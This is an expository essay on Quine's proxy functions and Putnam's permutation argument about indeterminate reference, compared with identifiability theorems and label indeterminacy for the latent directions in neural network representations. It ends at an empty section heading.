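# Quine's and Putnam's Arguments on Reference, and What a Neural Network's Directions Refer To

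## Reference, interpretation and what training leaves open

Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. "London" refers to a city, and "green" refers to a property that grass and some traffic lights share. Philosophers of language have long asked what establishes this relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) treats this question as part of the Representation Problem, which asks how beliefs and sentences connect to the states of affairs they represent.

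In the second half of the twentieth century, the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that the truth of a total theory, meaning all the sentences a speaker or community accepts, does not determine what its words refer to. Many different assignments of objects to words make the whole theory true, because one can systematically exchange the referents without changing any sentence's truth value. Quine called this result the inscrutability of reference, meaning that no fact settles which of several equally fitting schemes of reference is right.

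A similar worry arises in machine learning. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, and researchers often take some pattern in those numbers to stand for a concept, such as past tense or the presence of a pedestrian. Theorems about such networks show that training fixes the internal numbers only up to some class of transformations, but they don't establish what the patterns stand for. This looks much like inscrutability. How closely the two match depends on a distinction that three objects and a few arrows are enough to illustrate.

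### Interpretations

An interpretation assigns an object to each name and an extension to each predicate. A predicate is an expression, such as "is Jamaican", that is true of some things and false of others, and its extension is the set of things it is true of. For a predicate that relates two things, such as "is faster than", the extension is a set of ordered pairs. Together, these assignments determine whether each sentence is true or false.

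The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives an example with three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. In the intended interpretation, each name refers to the man who bears it. Another interpretation assigns the number 3 to "Bolt", 5 to "Powell" and 4 to "Gatlin", and applies "is Jamaican" to the odd numbers. All three sentences are still true. This is clearly not what they mean, but explaining what rules it out takes some work.

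*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) describes global descriptivism, the view that an interpretation is correct if it makes true all, or enough, of the platitudes that people find too obvious to question. The view is attractive because it covers every kind of word at once and needs no separate link from each word to its object. But it counts too many interpretations as correct. "Billy" could refer to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" to Billy, as long as the meanings of the predicates change to match.

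### Three objects in a chain

A small language describes three objects, a, b and c, with one arrow from a to b and another from b to c. It has the names "Ada" for a, "Ben" for b and "Cal" for c, and one predicate, "points to", whose extension consists of the pairs (a, b) and (b, c). Its simplest sentences are the nine from "Ada points to Ada" to "Cal points to Cal". "Ada points to Ben" and "Ben points to Cal" are true, and the other seven are false. Longer sentences use "not", "and", "some" and "every". Because all three objects have names, the truth values of the nine simplest sentences determine the truth values of the longer ones.

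Three objects can trade places in six ways, including the one in which each stays put. Another takes a to b, b to c and c to a, so that "Ada" now refers to b, "Ben" to c and "Cal" to a. If nothing else changes, "Ben points to Cal" becomes false, because there is no arrow from c to a. But we can apply the same exchange to the predicate's pairs, so that (a, b) becomes (b, c) and (b, c) becomes (c, a). Now "Ada points to Ben" is true because (b, c) is in the new extension, and "Ben points to Cal" is true because (c, a) is. The seven false sentences stay false because the extension contains no other pairs, so changing the names and the predicate together leaves every sentence's truth value the same.

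Exchanging referents and adjusting all predicates to match is a compensated relabelling, and it works for all six exchanges. The last two columns of the table concern a stricter test, in which the arrows must be preserved without any adjustment.

| Exchange | "Ada", "Ben", "Cal" refer to | Adjusted extension of "points to" | Chain survives unadjusted? | Cycle survives unadjusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
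| None | a, b, c | (a, b), (b, c) | Yes | Yes |
| a and b swap | b, a, c | (b, a), (a, c) | No | No |
| b and c swap | a, c, b | (a, c), (c, b) | No | No |
| a and c swap | c, b, a | (c, b), (b, a) | No | No |
| a to b, b to c, c to a | b, c, a | (b, c), (c, a) | No | Yes |
| a to c, c to b, b to a | c, a, b | (c, a), (a, b) | No | Yes |

Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* states the recipe for any structure. One chooses a one-to-one mapping π of the objects onto themselves, then lets each name refer to π of its old referent and each relation hold of π(x) and π(y) exactly when the old relation held of x and y. With at least two objects, the result can differ from the original if one of them has a name or if some relation holds in some cases and fails in others. Putnam's permutation argument rests on this theorem.

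The stricter test keeps the extension of "points to" fixed and moves only the objects. An exchange of objects that preserves every relation is called an automorphism. The chain has only the trivial automorphism, which sends each object to itself. Object a has only an outgoing arrow, c has only an incoming one, and b has both, so the arrows alone distinguish the three objects, and an exchange that preserves the arrows cannot move any of them.

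Adding an arrow from c back to a turns the chain into a cycle. Every object now has one arrow in and one arrow out, and the arrows don't distinguish the objects. Moving every object one step along the cycle gives back the same three arrows, as does moving every object two steps. With the trivial exchange, there are three automorphisms. Each of the remaining exchanges swaps two objects and reverses every arrow.

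Extra information can remove a structure's non-trivial automorphisms, but it leaves the compensated relabellings intact. If a is painted red and the language gains a word for red, the cycle loses both of its non-trivial automorphisms, because only a is red and so a has to stay where it is. A detailed enough structure may have no non-trivial automorphisms at all. All six compensated relabellings remain, however, because "red" gets a new extension containing whatever "Ada" now refers to. The same is true of any further vocabulary, which is why Quine and Putnam could aim their arguments at total theories, where one might have expected the richness of detail to help.

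Suppose instead that someone fixes an anchor from outside, a correspondence such as "Ada" referring to a. In the cycle, this one anchor is enough to fix what every name refers to, provided the arrows can't change. It doesn't rule out compensated relabelling, which can still swap b and c and reinterpret "points to" to match.

How closely a technical result resembles Quine's or Putnam's depends on what it holds fixed when the labels are reassigned. The resemblance is close if the rest of the system may adjust. If the relations must stay as they are, the indeterminacy exists only where there is a symmetry, and the philosophical arguments are a poor guide to how common such symmetries are.

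### Representations, directions and latent concepts

The representation of an input is the vector that a network computes for it, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, the step between two of these points can run parallel to the step between two others. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". It is natural to describe this as a direction for the superlative, meaning a line along which that concept supposedly varies. Researchers can measure whether the steps are parallel, but the label "superlative" is their interpretation.

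Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define a concept as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helped to generate the data. Tense and topic are examples, each with a limited number of possible values. They show that a language model's representation f(x) of a text x is approximately Av + b, where v lists the logarithms of the probabilities of each concept's values given the text, A is a matrix that mixes them, and b is a constant. This result depends on several assumptions, including that a text leaves almost no doubt about the values of its concepts. The theorem also assumes that the concepts exist, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

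Liu and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, v cannot be uniquely recovered from f(x), because many solutions fit the same representations. For any invertible matrix M, Av equals (AM⁻¹)(Mv), so one can scramble the concepts with M and adjust the mixing matrix to undo it. This is the same compensated relabelling as in the chain, carried out on vectors. A researcher can rule out some of these scrambles because most will not look like the log-probabilities of any sensible concept, but the representations alone give no grounds for ruling them out.

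Theorists usually state how much remains open by naming the transformations that the data cannot rule out. For example, a table of the distances between a country's towns fixes a map of them up to rotation, shift and reflection, since none of these changes the distances. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the general form. Let θ and θ′ be two settings of a model, and P_θ and P_θ′ the probabilities they assign to the data. The model is identifiable up to a relation ~ if P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′. In other words, any two settings that assign the same probabilities differ only by one of the named transformations.

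Everything then depends on how large the class is. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, work with three:

- Invertible linear transformations may rotate, stretch and shear the space. Parallel steps stay parallel, so the "easiest" and "luckiest" pattern survives, but angles and relative lengths in different directions carry no information.
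- Rigid transformations preserve distances and angles. They leave open which way the axes point.
- Signed permutations keep the set of axes and leave open only their order and which end of each counts as positive.

Identification up to a signed permutation is about the best one can hope for without outside help. Nelson and colleagues remark that there is no reasonable way to specify whether a model should record an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) reaches a similar result, identifying latent concepts up to a permutation and a separate invertible change of scale for each concept.

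These theorems describe an ideal case with unlimited data and perfect optimization, which real networks only roughly match. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the distance between corresponding vectors as a share of the width of the space. The average distance was about 22 per cent after the best reordering of coordinates, 15 per cent after the best rigid transformation with rescaling allowed, and 13 per cent after the best linear transformation. The permitted transformations therefore account for a good part of the difference between the two models, but some of it remains after any of them.

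### Coordinates, names and things in the world

Someone who asks what a direction in a network stands for may be asking any of three different questions.

Someone who asks what a direction refers to may want to know which coordinates the representation uses. This question is about numbers, and one can answer it without mentioning concepts. Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable if separate training runs yield the same one up to a given class of transformations. They call it structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden variables that generated the data. Every run might settle on the same representation even though it matches those variables poorly. Structural identifiability needs assumptions about the world as well as the model, for instance that the hidden variables are statistically independent and that the process turning them into data does not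 distort distances too badly. Checking such assumptions would generally take access to the hidden variables.

Even if training recovers ten latent variables perfectly, up to a signed permutation, the data and the model leave open which concept name goes with which variable. This is called label indeterminacy. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to assign the ten names, and 1,024 ways to choose the signs. Fokkema and colleagues resolve it with anchors. They take examples that people have labelled with the concepts' values, regress each concept on all the learned variables, and match it to the variable that predicts it best. They prove that with enough labels the matching is correct with high probability, provided that the learned variables are not too strongly correlated. If two variables always rise and fall together, no number of labels is enough to distinguish them.

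Finally, they may want to know which things in the world the concept refers to. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, discuss a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The designers name two internal variables "pedestrian" and "red_light", and train the car only on whether it stops when it should. The "red_light" variable may end up responding to pedestrians as well as to red lights, and the car will still stop correctly every time. The fault becomes dangerous if the rule changes, say to let the car proceed in an emergency when nobody is on the road. Swapping the two names would not fix the fault, because the variable matches neither of the designers' concepts.

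Labelled images would help here, but only partly. A variable that is active in exactly those images that people have labelled "red light" might stand for the lamp, for a patch of red on the camera's sensor, or for the fact that traffic may not enter the junction. These occur together in ordinary driving, so the labels fit all of them equally well. Quine's and Putnam's arguments are about questions of this kind, about what something refers to, whereas most identifiability theorems are about coordinates. Results about one do not apply to the other without further argument.

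The comparison starts with Quine's and Putnam's arguments because they use compensated relabelling in its most general form. The next case is the closest technical result, a theorem about language models that make the same predictions. Two sets of experiments, one on networks that learn to add handwritten digits and one on matching embedding spaces without paired examples, then show how much depends on symmetry in practice. The last three cases are proposals for narrowing the candidates by causal links, by natural properties, and by the linearity, sparsity and simplicity that researchers look for in networks. They come last because each has to be judged by which exchanges it can block.

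## Quine's proxy functions

Quine gave two arguments for the inscrutability of reference. The first, from 1960, uses a single foreign word that a translator could understand in several ways. The second, which he later came to rely on, uses a general method for exchanging all the objects of a theory at once. Only this method is a compensated relabelling in the strict sense, so an objection to the translation example need not apply to it.

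### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine describes a linguist working on a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". On later occasions, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" and notes what prompts the speaker to assent or dissent. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt assent together with those that would prompt dissent. If the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" matches that of the one-word English sentence "Rabbit", the linguist can translate "Gavagai" as a remark that a rabbit is there.

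It doesn't follow that "gavagai" applies to rabbits. It might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, the brief temporal segments of a rabbit's life. Quine adds that it might name a single scattered object consisting of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract universal rabbithood. Each of these is present wherever the others are, so the speaker would assent in the same situations whichever one the word referred to.

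Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of it, to a stage of it and to a portion of the scattered object. Questions about identity look more promising. The linguist could point twice and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The correct answer would depend on what gavagais are:

| "Gavagai" applies to | Ear and foot of one rabbit, same moment | One ear, a minute apart | Two rabbits | What the local word for "same" must mean if the answers are yes, yes, no |
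|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | Same | Same | Different | "is identical with" |
| Undetached rabbit parts | Different | Same | Different | "is part of the same rabbit as" |
| Rabbit stages | Same | Different | Different | "is a stage of the same rabbit as" |

Even if the speaker answers yes, yes and no, this doesn't show that gavagais are rabbits, because the linguist had to ask the question in the local language and so had already decided which expression means "is the same as". The last column translates that expression for each candidate, and every translation fits the three answers. Asking whether there are one or two gavagais raises the same problem, because the linguist must first translate numerals and plurals. Quine argues that all these devices depend on one another. A linguist who has translated "same" can translate "gavagai", and vice versa, but the speaker's behaviour alone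 settles neither translation.

Quine accepts that linguists in practice assume the speaker resembles us in having a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts, but he denies that anything in the speaker's behaviour makes this assumption correct. Williams (2008) summarizes the claim in *Gavagai again*, writing that one can take "rabbit" to refer to rabbits, slices or parts without much effect on which sentences count as true.

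Gareth Evans replied in *Identity and Predication* (1975) by looking at how predicates combine. Shown a brown rabbit with a white tail, a speaker who knows the local word for "white" will dissent from "white gavagai". If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, the speaker ought to assent, since the tail is a white rabbit part. The translator could say that "white" really means "part of a white animal". But the same speaker assents to "white tail", and this tail is not part of a white animal. So "white" would need one meaning next to "gavagai" and another next to "tail", and other adjectives would need similar patches. The patched scheme doesn't explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard before, while the scheme on which "gavagai" applies to rabbits explains this easily.

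How much this proves depends on whether a simpler account of how words combine is evidence about what they refer to. Evans thought it is, because he held that a theory of meaning has to explain the speaker's ability. Someone who thinks that a translation only has to match sentences with sentences can say that the simpler scheme is merely more convenient. Evans's position seems stronger, because the alternative scheme needs more and more patches and nobody has shown that they could always succeed. But the need for patches is a weakness of this particular example. Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that a rabbit has many parts, so going from rabbits to parts replaces one object with many, and the translator has to adjust words such as "same" to compensate. Quine's later argument avoids this problem, and Nimtz takes this to be why Quine all but abandoned the earlier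 one.

### Exchanging every object at once

A proxy function f is a one-to-one rule that assigns each object of a theory an object as its proxy. Quine requires the rule to be explicit, meaning that anyone who can specify x can also specify f(x). He then reinterprets "x is a rabbit" as "x is f of a rabbit" (*Pursuit of Truth*, 1990, quoted in Reynolds, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, 1994). The names' references shift to match, as in the chain of three objects. The proxies may be the theory's own objects in a new order, the case Putnam later made famous, or things of another kind, such as regions of space-time or sets.

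One of Quine's examples maps each physical object to its cosmic complement, which is everything in the physical universe apart from that object. With two animals called Pip and Tam, a few sentences change as follows:

| Sentence | After reinterpretation |
|---|---|
| Pip is a rabbit. | Pip's complement is the complement of a rabbit. |
| Every rabbit is furry. | Every complement of a rabbit is the complement of a furry thing. |
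| Pip is furry. | Pip's complement is the complement of a furry thing. |
| Pip is not Tam. | Pip's complement is not Tam's complement. |

Because no two objects share a complement, the two sentences in each row are either both true or both false. In both columns the third sentence follows from the first two, since the inference depends only on the sentences' logical structure, which the exchange doesn't change. Two rabbits have two complements, so "same", "two" and the plural keep their ordinary translations. Evans's objection doesn't apply here either, because "white" has the same new meaning in every combination. "White rabbit" now applies to whatever is both the complement of a white thing and the complement of a rabbit, and these are exactly the complements of white rabbits.

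Quine argued that we can reinterpret observation sentences too, even though people see the rabbit and not the rest of the universe. His reason was that stimulation prompts assent to whole sentences. A flash of fur and ears makes a speaker ready to say "That's a rabbit", whatever object we assign to the word "rabbit". He called this the semantic primacy of sentences.

Nimtz reduces the argument to two premises. One is that a speaker's verbal behaviour, including dispositions to behave, fully determines meaning and reference. The other is that this behaviour is compatible with indefinitely many, radically different interpretations. If both are true, no fact makes one interpretation the right one. Quine later wrote that "indeterminacy" would have been a better word than "inscrutability", since he didn't mean that the true reference is hidden from us. He also distinguished this claim from his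 more controversial thesis that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. Even if every sentence had one correct translation, reference would still be indeterminate, because the reinterpretations of the words in a sentence cancel out.

Quine's model for this was arithmetic. One standard definition says the number 5 is the set of all five-membered sets, and another says it is the set of the numbers below it. The definitions can't both be right about what 5 is, yet arithmetic works equally well with either. Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, describes Quine's later philosophy as an extension of this attitude from numbers to everything else. Quine wrote in *Things and Their Place in Theories* (1981) that "structure is what matters to a theory", and not which objects it has.

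### The background language

If no fact settles what "rabbit" refers to, it is unclear what people mean when they say it refers to rabbits. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) Quine answered that such statements make sense relative to a background language and a way of translating into it. If we translate a speaker's "rabbit" as our own word "rabbit", the speaker refers to rabbits. If we translate it as "complement of a rabbit", the speaker refers to complements of rabbits. Quine compared reference to position, which an object has only relative to a frame of reference. Asking what the words of the background language refer to requires another background language. In practice we stop this regress by taking our own language at face value.

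The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted the inscrutability of reference but argued in a 1979 paper that it does not support ontological relativity. When people describe positions, they can say which frame of reference they are using, and others can then work out the positions. Speakers cannot specify a scheme of reference in the same way, because they have only words and gestures to do it with, and by Quine's own argument these fit every scheme. "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" is true under all of them, provided that "mean" changes along with the other words. So there is nothing for reference to be relative to. For Davidson, the evidence leaves open which of several languages a person speaks, all of which give every sentence the same truth conditions.

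This seems right. It removes the relative facts about reference that Quine offered in place of absolute ones, but it doesn't weaken the proxy-function argument itself. Greimann finds a more modest view in some of Quine's later writings, on which to translate a word is only to claim that it has the same referent as another word, whatever that referent is. Davidson's objection doesn't apply to this view, but only because the view treats reference as a relation between one language and another.

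Greimann's own criticism is that a reformulated theory still needs its original objects, contrary to what Quine claimed. Suppose "Fido is a dog" becomes "the space-time region of Fido is the space-time region of a dog". The new sentence is about regions, but no region is the region of a dog unless there are dogs. Quine could replace "region of a dog" with a single invented predicate, "dogizing region", so that "dog" is no longer a term for objects. But a region dogizes only if a dog occupies it. Greimann compares this to "someone is married", which requires two people to exist although it seems to mention only one.

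That is a serious problem for Quine's claim that a theory can get rid of its objects. It is less of a problem for inscrutability, which doesn't require anything to go out of existence. Even if dogs and the regions they occupy both exist, we can still ask which of them the word "dog" refers to. Quine rejected the idea that all the alternative inventories of the world are true together. He thought it confuses truth with support from the evidence, and he remained a realist about physical objects. His remark about structure is therefore safest read as the claim that observation doesn't favour one choice of objects over another with the same structure.

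### What behaviour rules out

Reynolds doubts even that much. His example is a proxy function f that takes London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London, and leaves everything else in place. "London is foggy" then becomes "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where the f-inverse of a thing is whatever f maps to it. Suppose someone receives convincing but misleading evidence that Everest never existed, while London looks as foggy as ever. They will still assent to "London is foggy", but not to the longer sentence, because they now believe that "f(London)" refers to nothing. The two sentences are therefore not associated with the same stimulations, contrary to what Quine said.

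One can try to repair the function, for example by letting London stand for itself if Everest doesn't exist, or by using numbers as proxies, on the grounds that no experience could show that there are no numbers. Quine couldn't use the second repair, because he held that experience could in principle lead us to revise even mathematics. Reynolds adds that no repair of this kind would make the inferences match again, because the longer sentence implies that something is f(London), and nothing similar follows from the short one.

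The difficulty is real, but it lies in the interpreter's description of the new scheme. Quine leaves the speaker's sentences unchanged and changes only what their words stand for. The speaker never considers the sentence about f(London), so its different links to evidence don't show up in the speaker's behaviour. Reynolds anticipates this objection, and notes that the extra inferences would appear even if f mapped every object to itself. He replies that Quine treats evidence about reference as evidence about translation, and so needs the two translations to be equally good. To avoid this, Quine would have to say how evidence about reference differs from evidence about translation, which is awkward for someone who thinks that only whole sentences have a direct connection to evidence. Reynolds has found a gap in Quine's defence of his conclusion, but he hasn't found any behaviour that favours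 London over Everest.

Some recent criticism concerns the argument's formal side. Quine never wrote out a background theory in which one could define a proxy function from, say, elephants to ants. A theory of elephants might include the sentence that they are the largest land mammals, and a theory of ants the sentence that each is a queen, a worker or a larva. These theories differ in structure, so one can't simply be turned into the other. That would require a third theory, in which ants take the place of elephants under newly defined predicates. Critics also object that changing the objects would make a difference in physics, since electrons produce diffraction patterns and elephants don't.

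The objection from physics leaves out the compensating change to the predicates. When we reinterpret "electron" to apply to the proxies of electrons, we also reinterpret "diffracts" to apply to the proxies of things that diffract, so every prediction stays the same. The request for a third theory is fair, and Quine should have been more explicit about it, but his recipe for reinterpreting the predicates is a way to produce one. An explicit function still has to be stated in a language in which we can already talk about both elephants and ants. Like Davidson's objection, this is awkward for Quine because his argument starts from words whose reference nobody is questioning yet.

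Nimtz accepts Quine's view that behaviour determines reference, and argues that behaviour rules out far more than Quine thought. His first point is that preserving the truth values that sentences happen to have is not enough. People assent to "It's raining" on some occasions and not on others, so a correct interpretation has to give each sentence the right truth value in every possible situation. One can meet this requirement by applying the proxy function in every situation. Nimtz then adds four further restrictions:

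- A change in the weather makes people stop asserting "It's raining", but no such change makes them stop asserting "Tigers are carnivores". Some utterances therefore depend on the situation, and Nimtz concludes that an object and its proxy must turn up in the same situations. This excludes numbers and cosmic complements.
- People react to particular regions of a scene. A tiger approaching from behind prompts no remark until someone notices it. So the proxy must be where the object is, which excludes shadows.
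- A speaker who uses "tiger" in the same way on two similar occasions should be applying it to the same kind of thing, and not to a nose on one and a whole tiger on the other.
- Tigers cause people to say "tiger", so their proxies must be capable of causing things too. Nimtz thinks that this excludes centres of gravity.

Only a few candidates remain for what "tiger" might refer to, namely tigers, their surfaces or their textures. Quine and Davidson don't distinguish causes finely enough to choose among these, so Nimtz allows that reference may be somewhat blurred, but he denies that it is radically indeterminate.

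Nimtz is surely right that people's utterances depend on particular parts of their surroundings. But a proxy function doesn't change what prompts each sentence. The same striped shape prompts "A tiger!" whether "tiger" refers to the animal or to the rest of the universe. To conclude that the referent must be where the striped shape is, we have to assume that words in such sentences refer to things in the region that prompts them. Most people would accept this premise, but it is already a theory of reference, closely related to the causal theories, so Quine can ask what in the speaker's behaviour supports it. If the premise holds, the remaining cases look much like the ones he started from in 1960, with a rabbit's surface in place of its ear.

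### Learning a word

Psychologists often treat gavagai as a problem about learning, because a child who hears a new word could attach infinitely many meanings to it. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, prove that children can still learn words with very weak assumptions rather than powerful built-in ones.

In their basic model a learner hears one word again and again in different situations. Each time, the true meaning comes to mind along with some wrong ones, and the learner strikes out every candidate that fails to come to mind. The wrong meanings have a ranking, and the m-th most plausible comes to mind with probability cm^(−γ), where c is below 1 and γ is positive. The chance that it survives t exposures is this probability raised to the power t. Added up over all wrong meanings, these chances come to

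c^t (1 + 2^(−γt) + 3^(−γt) + …).

The sum is finite once t is greater than 1/γ, and it shrinks towards zero as t grows. The learner can therefore identify the true meaning in finite time with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

The wrong meanings can be almost equally likely to come to mind. With c = 0.99 and γ = 0.01, the most plausible one comes to mind on 99 per cent of occasions and the millionth on about 86 per cent, and the average number per occasion is infinite. Even so, the formula that Blythe and colleagues give for the slowest learners implies that all but one in a thousand will have learned the word after about 690 exposures. In their simulations this time didn't depend on the number of candidates, which went up to almost 17 million. A learner who keeps count of how often each candidate comes to mind, instead of striking candidates out, can learn the word even if the true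 meaning comes to mind less than half the time, as long as it does so more often than any other. Learning can fail if the probabilities fall only logarithmically with rank, but this matters only with more than about 10^18 candidates.

The proof assumes that each wrong meaning has some chance of not coming to mind. Blythe and colleagues recognize that Quine was mainly concerned with meanings that apply in exactly the same situations as the true one, and they accept that comparing situations can't separate these. A learner in the model might still drop "undetached rabbit part" because it once failed to come to mind, but the learner would have no evidence against it, since rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is. Another learner, whose ranking favoured rabbit parts, could settle on that meaning just as quickly, and with suitable meanings for "same" and "two" would communicate with everyone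 else without trouble.

The model also assumes from the start that the word has one true meaning. This is reasonable in a study of how learners find a meaning, but Quine denies that there is such a fact to find. A ranking that human beings share may be what makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits, but that is a further claim about reference, much like the proposal that words refer to the more natural candidates, and the mathematics of learning doesn't establish it. This claim also assumes that when the candidate "rabbit" comes to a learner's mind, the learner is thinking of rabbits and not of their proxies.

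## Putnam's permutation argument

Nimtz requires an interpretation to give each sentence the right truth value in every possible situation. Hilary Putnam had already met this requirement in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), with an argument that rearranges a theory's own objects. Quine thought we could accept that reference is inscrutable, whereas Putnam thought the result absurd and blamed the picture of language and the world that leads to it.

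### The theorem and its proof

Let I be an interpretation over a domain D, the set of all things under discussion, and let J be the compensated relabelling of I by a one-to-one mapping π of D onto itself. If "Ajax" refers to the object a under I, it refers to π(a) under J. The extension of "chases" under J contains the pair (π(a), π(b)) exactly when its extension under I contains (a, b). According to the theorem, every sentence has the same truth value under J as under I.

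The proof is by induction. The match holds for the simplest sentences, and each way of building a longer sentence preserves it. Sentences with "everything" and "something" are built from formulas with variables, such as "x chases Betty", so the induction has to cover these formulas too, with x standing for π(d) under J whenever it stands for d under I.

- "Ajax chases Betty" is true under J if (π(a), π(b)) is in the new extension. Because π never sends two objects to the same one, this happens exactly when (a, b) is in the old extension, so the sentence is true under both interpretations or neither.
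- "Ajax is identical with Betty" is true under J if π(a) = π(b), and for the same reason this happens exactly when a = b.
- "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the parts, which already match.
- "Everything chases Betty" is true if "x chases Betty" holds whatever x stands for. Because π maps D onto the whole of D, every object is π of something, and going through all the objects under J amounts to going through them under I in a different order. The same reasoning covers "something".

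Some words keep their reference under every permutation of the objects. Sher, in *The model-theoretic argument*, calls these words formal, and they include "is identical with", "something" and expressions for number. Logicians can read "Something is a cat" as the claim that the set of cats belongs to the collection of all non-empty sets. A permutation maps every non-empty set to a non-empty set, and every non-empty set is the image of one, so the collection that "something" refers to does not change. The permutation argument therefore affects words such as "cat" and "cause" but not "two".

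### Cats, cherries and possible worlds

So far the theorem covers only the truth values that sentences actually have. To also preserve their truth values in other possible worlds (complete ways things could have been), Putnam let the reinterpretation vary from world to world. He sorted the worlds into three kinds and defined two new words, "cat*" and "mat*", whose extensions depend on the kind of world.

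| Kind of world | "A cat is on a mat" | "Cat*" applies to | "Mat*" applies to | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | True | Cherries | Trees | True, since a cherry is on a tree |
| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | True | Cats | Mats | True, since a cat is on a mat |
| No cat is on a mat | False | Cherries | Quarks | False, since no cherry is on a quark |

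Our world is presumably of the first kind, so cat\*s here are cherries and mat\*s are trees. The two sentences have the same truth value in every row, so they have the same truth conditions. If someone meant cat\* by "cat" and mat\* by "mat", their sentence would be true in exactly the same worlds as ours, even though their word "cat" would refer to cherries here.

The example handles only one sentence. It keeps the ordinary meaning of "on", and its reinterpretation of "cat" would make "Some cats are furry" false, since cherries aren't furry. The book's appendix extends the argument to the rest of the language. For each world w, one chooses a permutation of the things in w and replaces every predicate's extension in w with its image under that permutation. The theorem then applies to each world separately, so every sentence keeps its truth value in all of them. If a predicate applies to some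 things in w but not others, one can choose a permutation that changes its extension.

One objection to cat*s is that they are a trick, because whether something is a cat* depends on what is hanging from trees elsewhere. Putnam replied that "cat" would look contrived to people who had started with the starred words and suitable partners for "cherry" and the others, because they would have to define "cat" by cases. He seems right about the definitions, so a critic needs some objective difference between being a cat and being a cat*. Lewis later appealed to this sort of difference.

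Names are harder to reinterpret than predicates. In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) discusses the logician Vann McGee's objection that many names are rigid, meaning that they refer to the same object in every world where it exists and to nothing in the others. If the mapping sends Ajax to Betty in this world and to Chad in another, the reinterpreted name "Ajax" isn't rigid. We could instead use the same mapping in every world, for instance one that swaps Ajax and Betty. But in a world that contains Betty and not Ajax, the reinterpreted name would refer to Betty, so "Ajax exists" would be true where it used to be false.

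One way around the difficulty is to swap objects that exist in exactly the same worlds. Suppose that sets exist, and that the set whose only member is Ajax exists in exactly the worlds where Ajax does. We can then swap every ordinary object with the set that has it as its only member and leave everything else in place. This mapping works in every world, and under the new interpretation "Ajax" refers rigidly to a set. McGee's requirement therefore excludes many rival interpretations, including any on which "Ajax" names a particular cherry that might have existed without him, but it still leaves more than one.

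### Arguments from other theorems

Putnam also used two results from mathematical logic that philosophers often discuss together with the permutation theorem. One is the completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent theory in a countable first-order language (one whose quantifiers range only over objects) has an interpretation in the natural numbers that makes it true. The theory only has to be consistent, whereas the permutation argument starts from an interpretation that already makes the theory true. The completeness theorem therefore supports the further conclusion that if any assignment of referents that makes a theory true is good enough, then an ideal theory, which is at least consistent, can't be false. For that reason, Button treats this as a separate argument.

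The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems imply that if a countable set of first-order sentences is true in some infinite domain, it is true in domains of every infinite size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* applies this to a consistent ideal theory according to which the world is infinite, and assumes that the world is in fact infinite. The theory then has a model with as many objects as there are things in the world. Pairing the model's objects one to one with those things gives the theory's terms referents in the world that make the theory true.

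These arguments can change a theory's structure, which a permutation never does. Sher's example is "uncountable", a word for collections too large for even an endless list. Under some interpretations of first-order set theory, the word applies to sets that would fit in such a list. A realist can exclude these cases by using second-order logic, which also quantifies over collections of objects, and insisting that the quantifiers range over all such collections. Button notes that this doesn't block the permutation argument, because the permuted interpretation has the same structure as the original and so satisfies the same conditions on structure.

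The logician Timothy Bays questioned the mathematics in Putnam's arguments. To show that a theory has unintended models, Putnam had to work in some mathematical theory of models. A realist might reject this second theory, or accept it and point out that Putnam had shown nothing about its own unintended models. In his paper on the metamathematics, Button replies that Putnam's main arguments require very little mathematics and that the realist provides the crucial premise. Anyone who thinks a theory is true must think it has at least one model, and the permutation theorem produces the others. Bays was right about a third argument, on a disputed axiom of set theory, where Putnam mistakenly applied a theorem about sets to a collection too large to be a set, but this mistake doesn't affect the permutation argument about cats and cherries.

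Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought the advanced theorems were mostly a distraction. Given a consistent theory and a world with enough things in it, one can copy any model of the theory onto the things in the world so that the theory comes out true. A consistent theory can therefore be wrong only about the size of the world, for example by describing a finite world as infinite. Lewis found this conclusion almost as incredible as the claim that an ideal theory can't be mistaken at all.

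### The target

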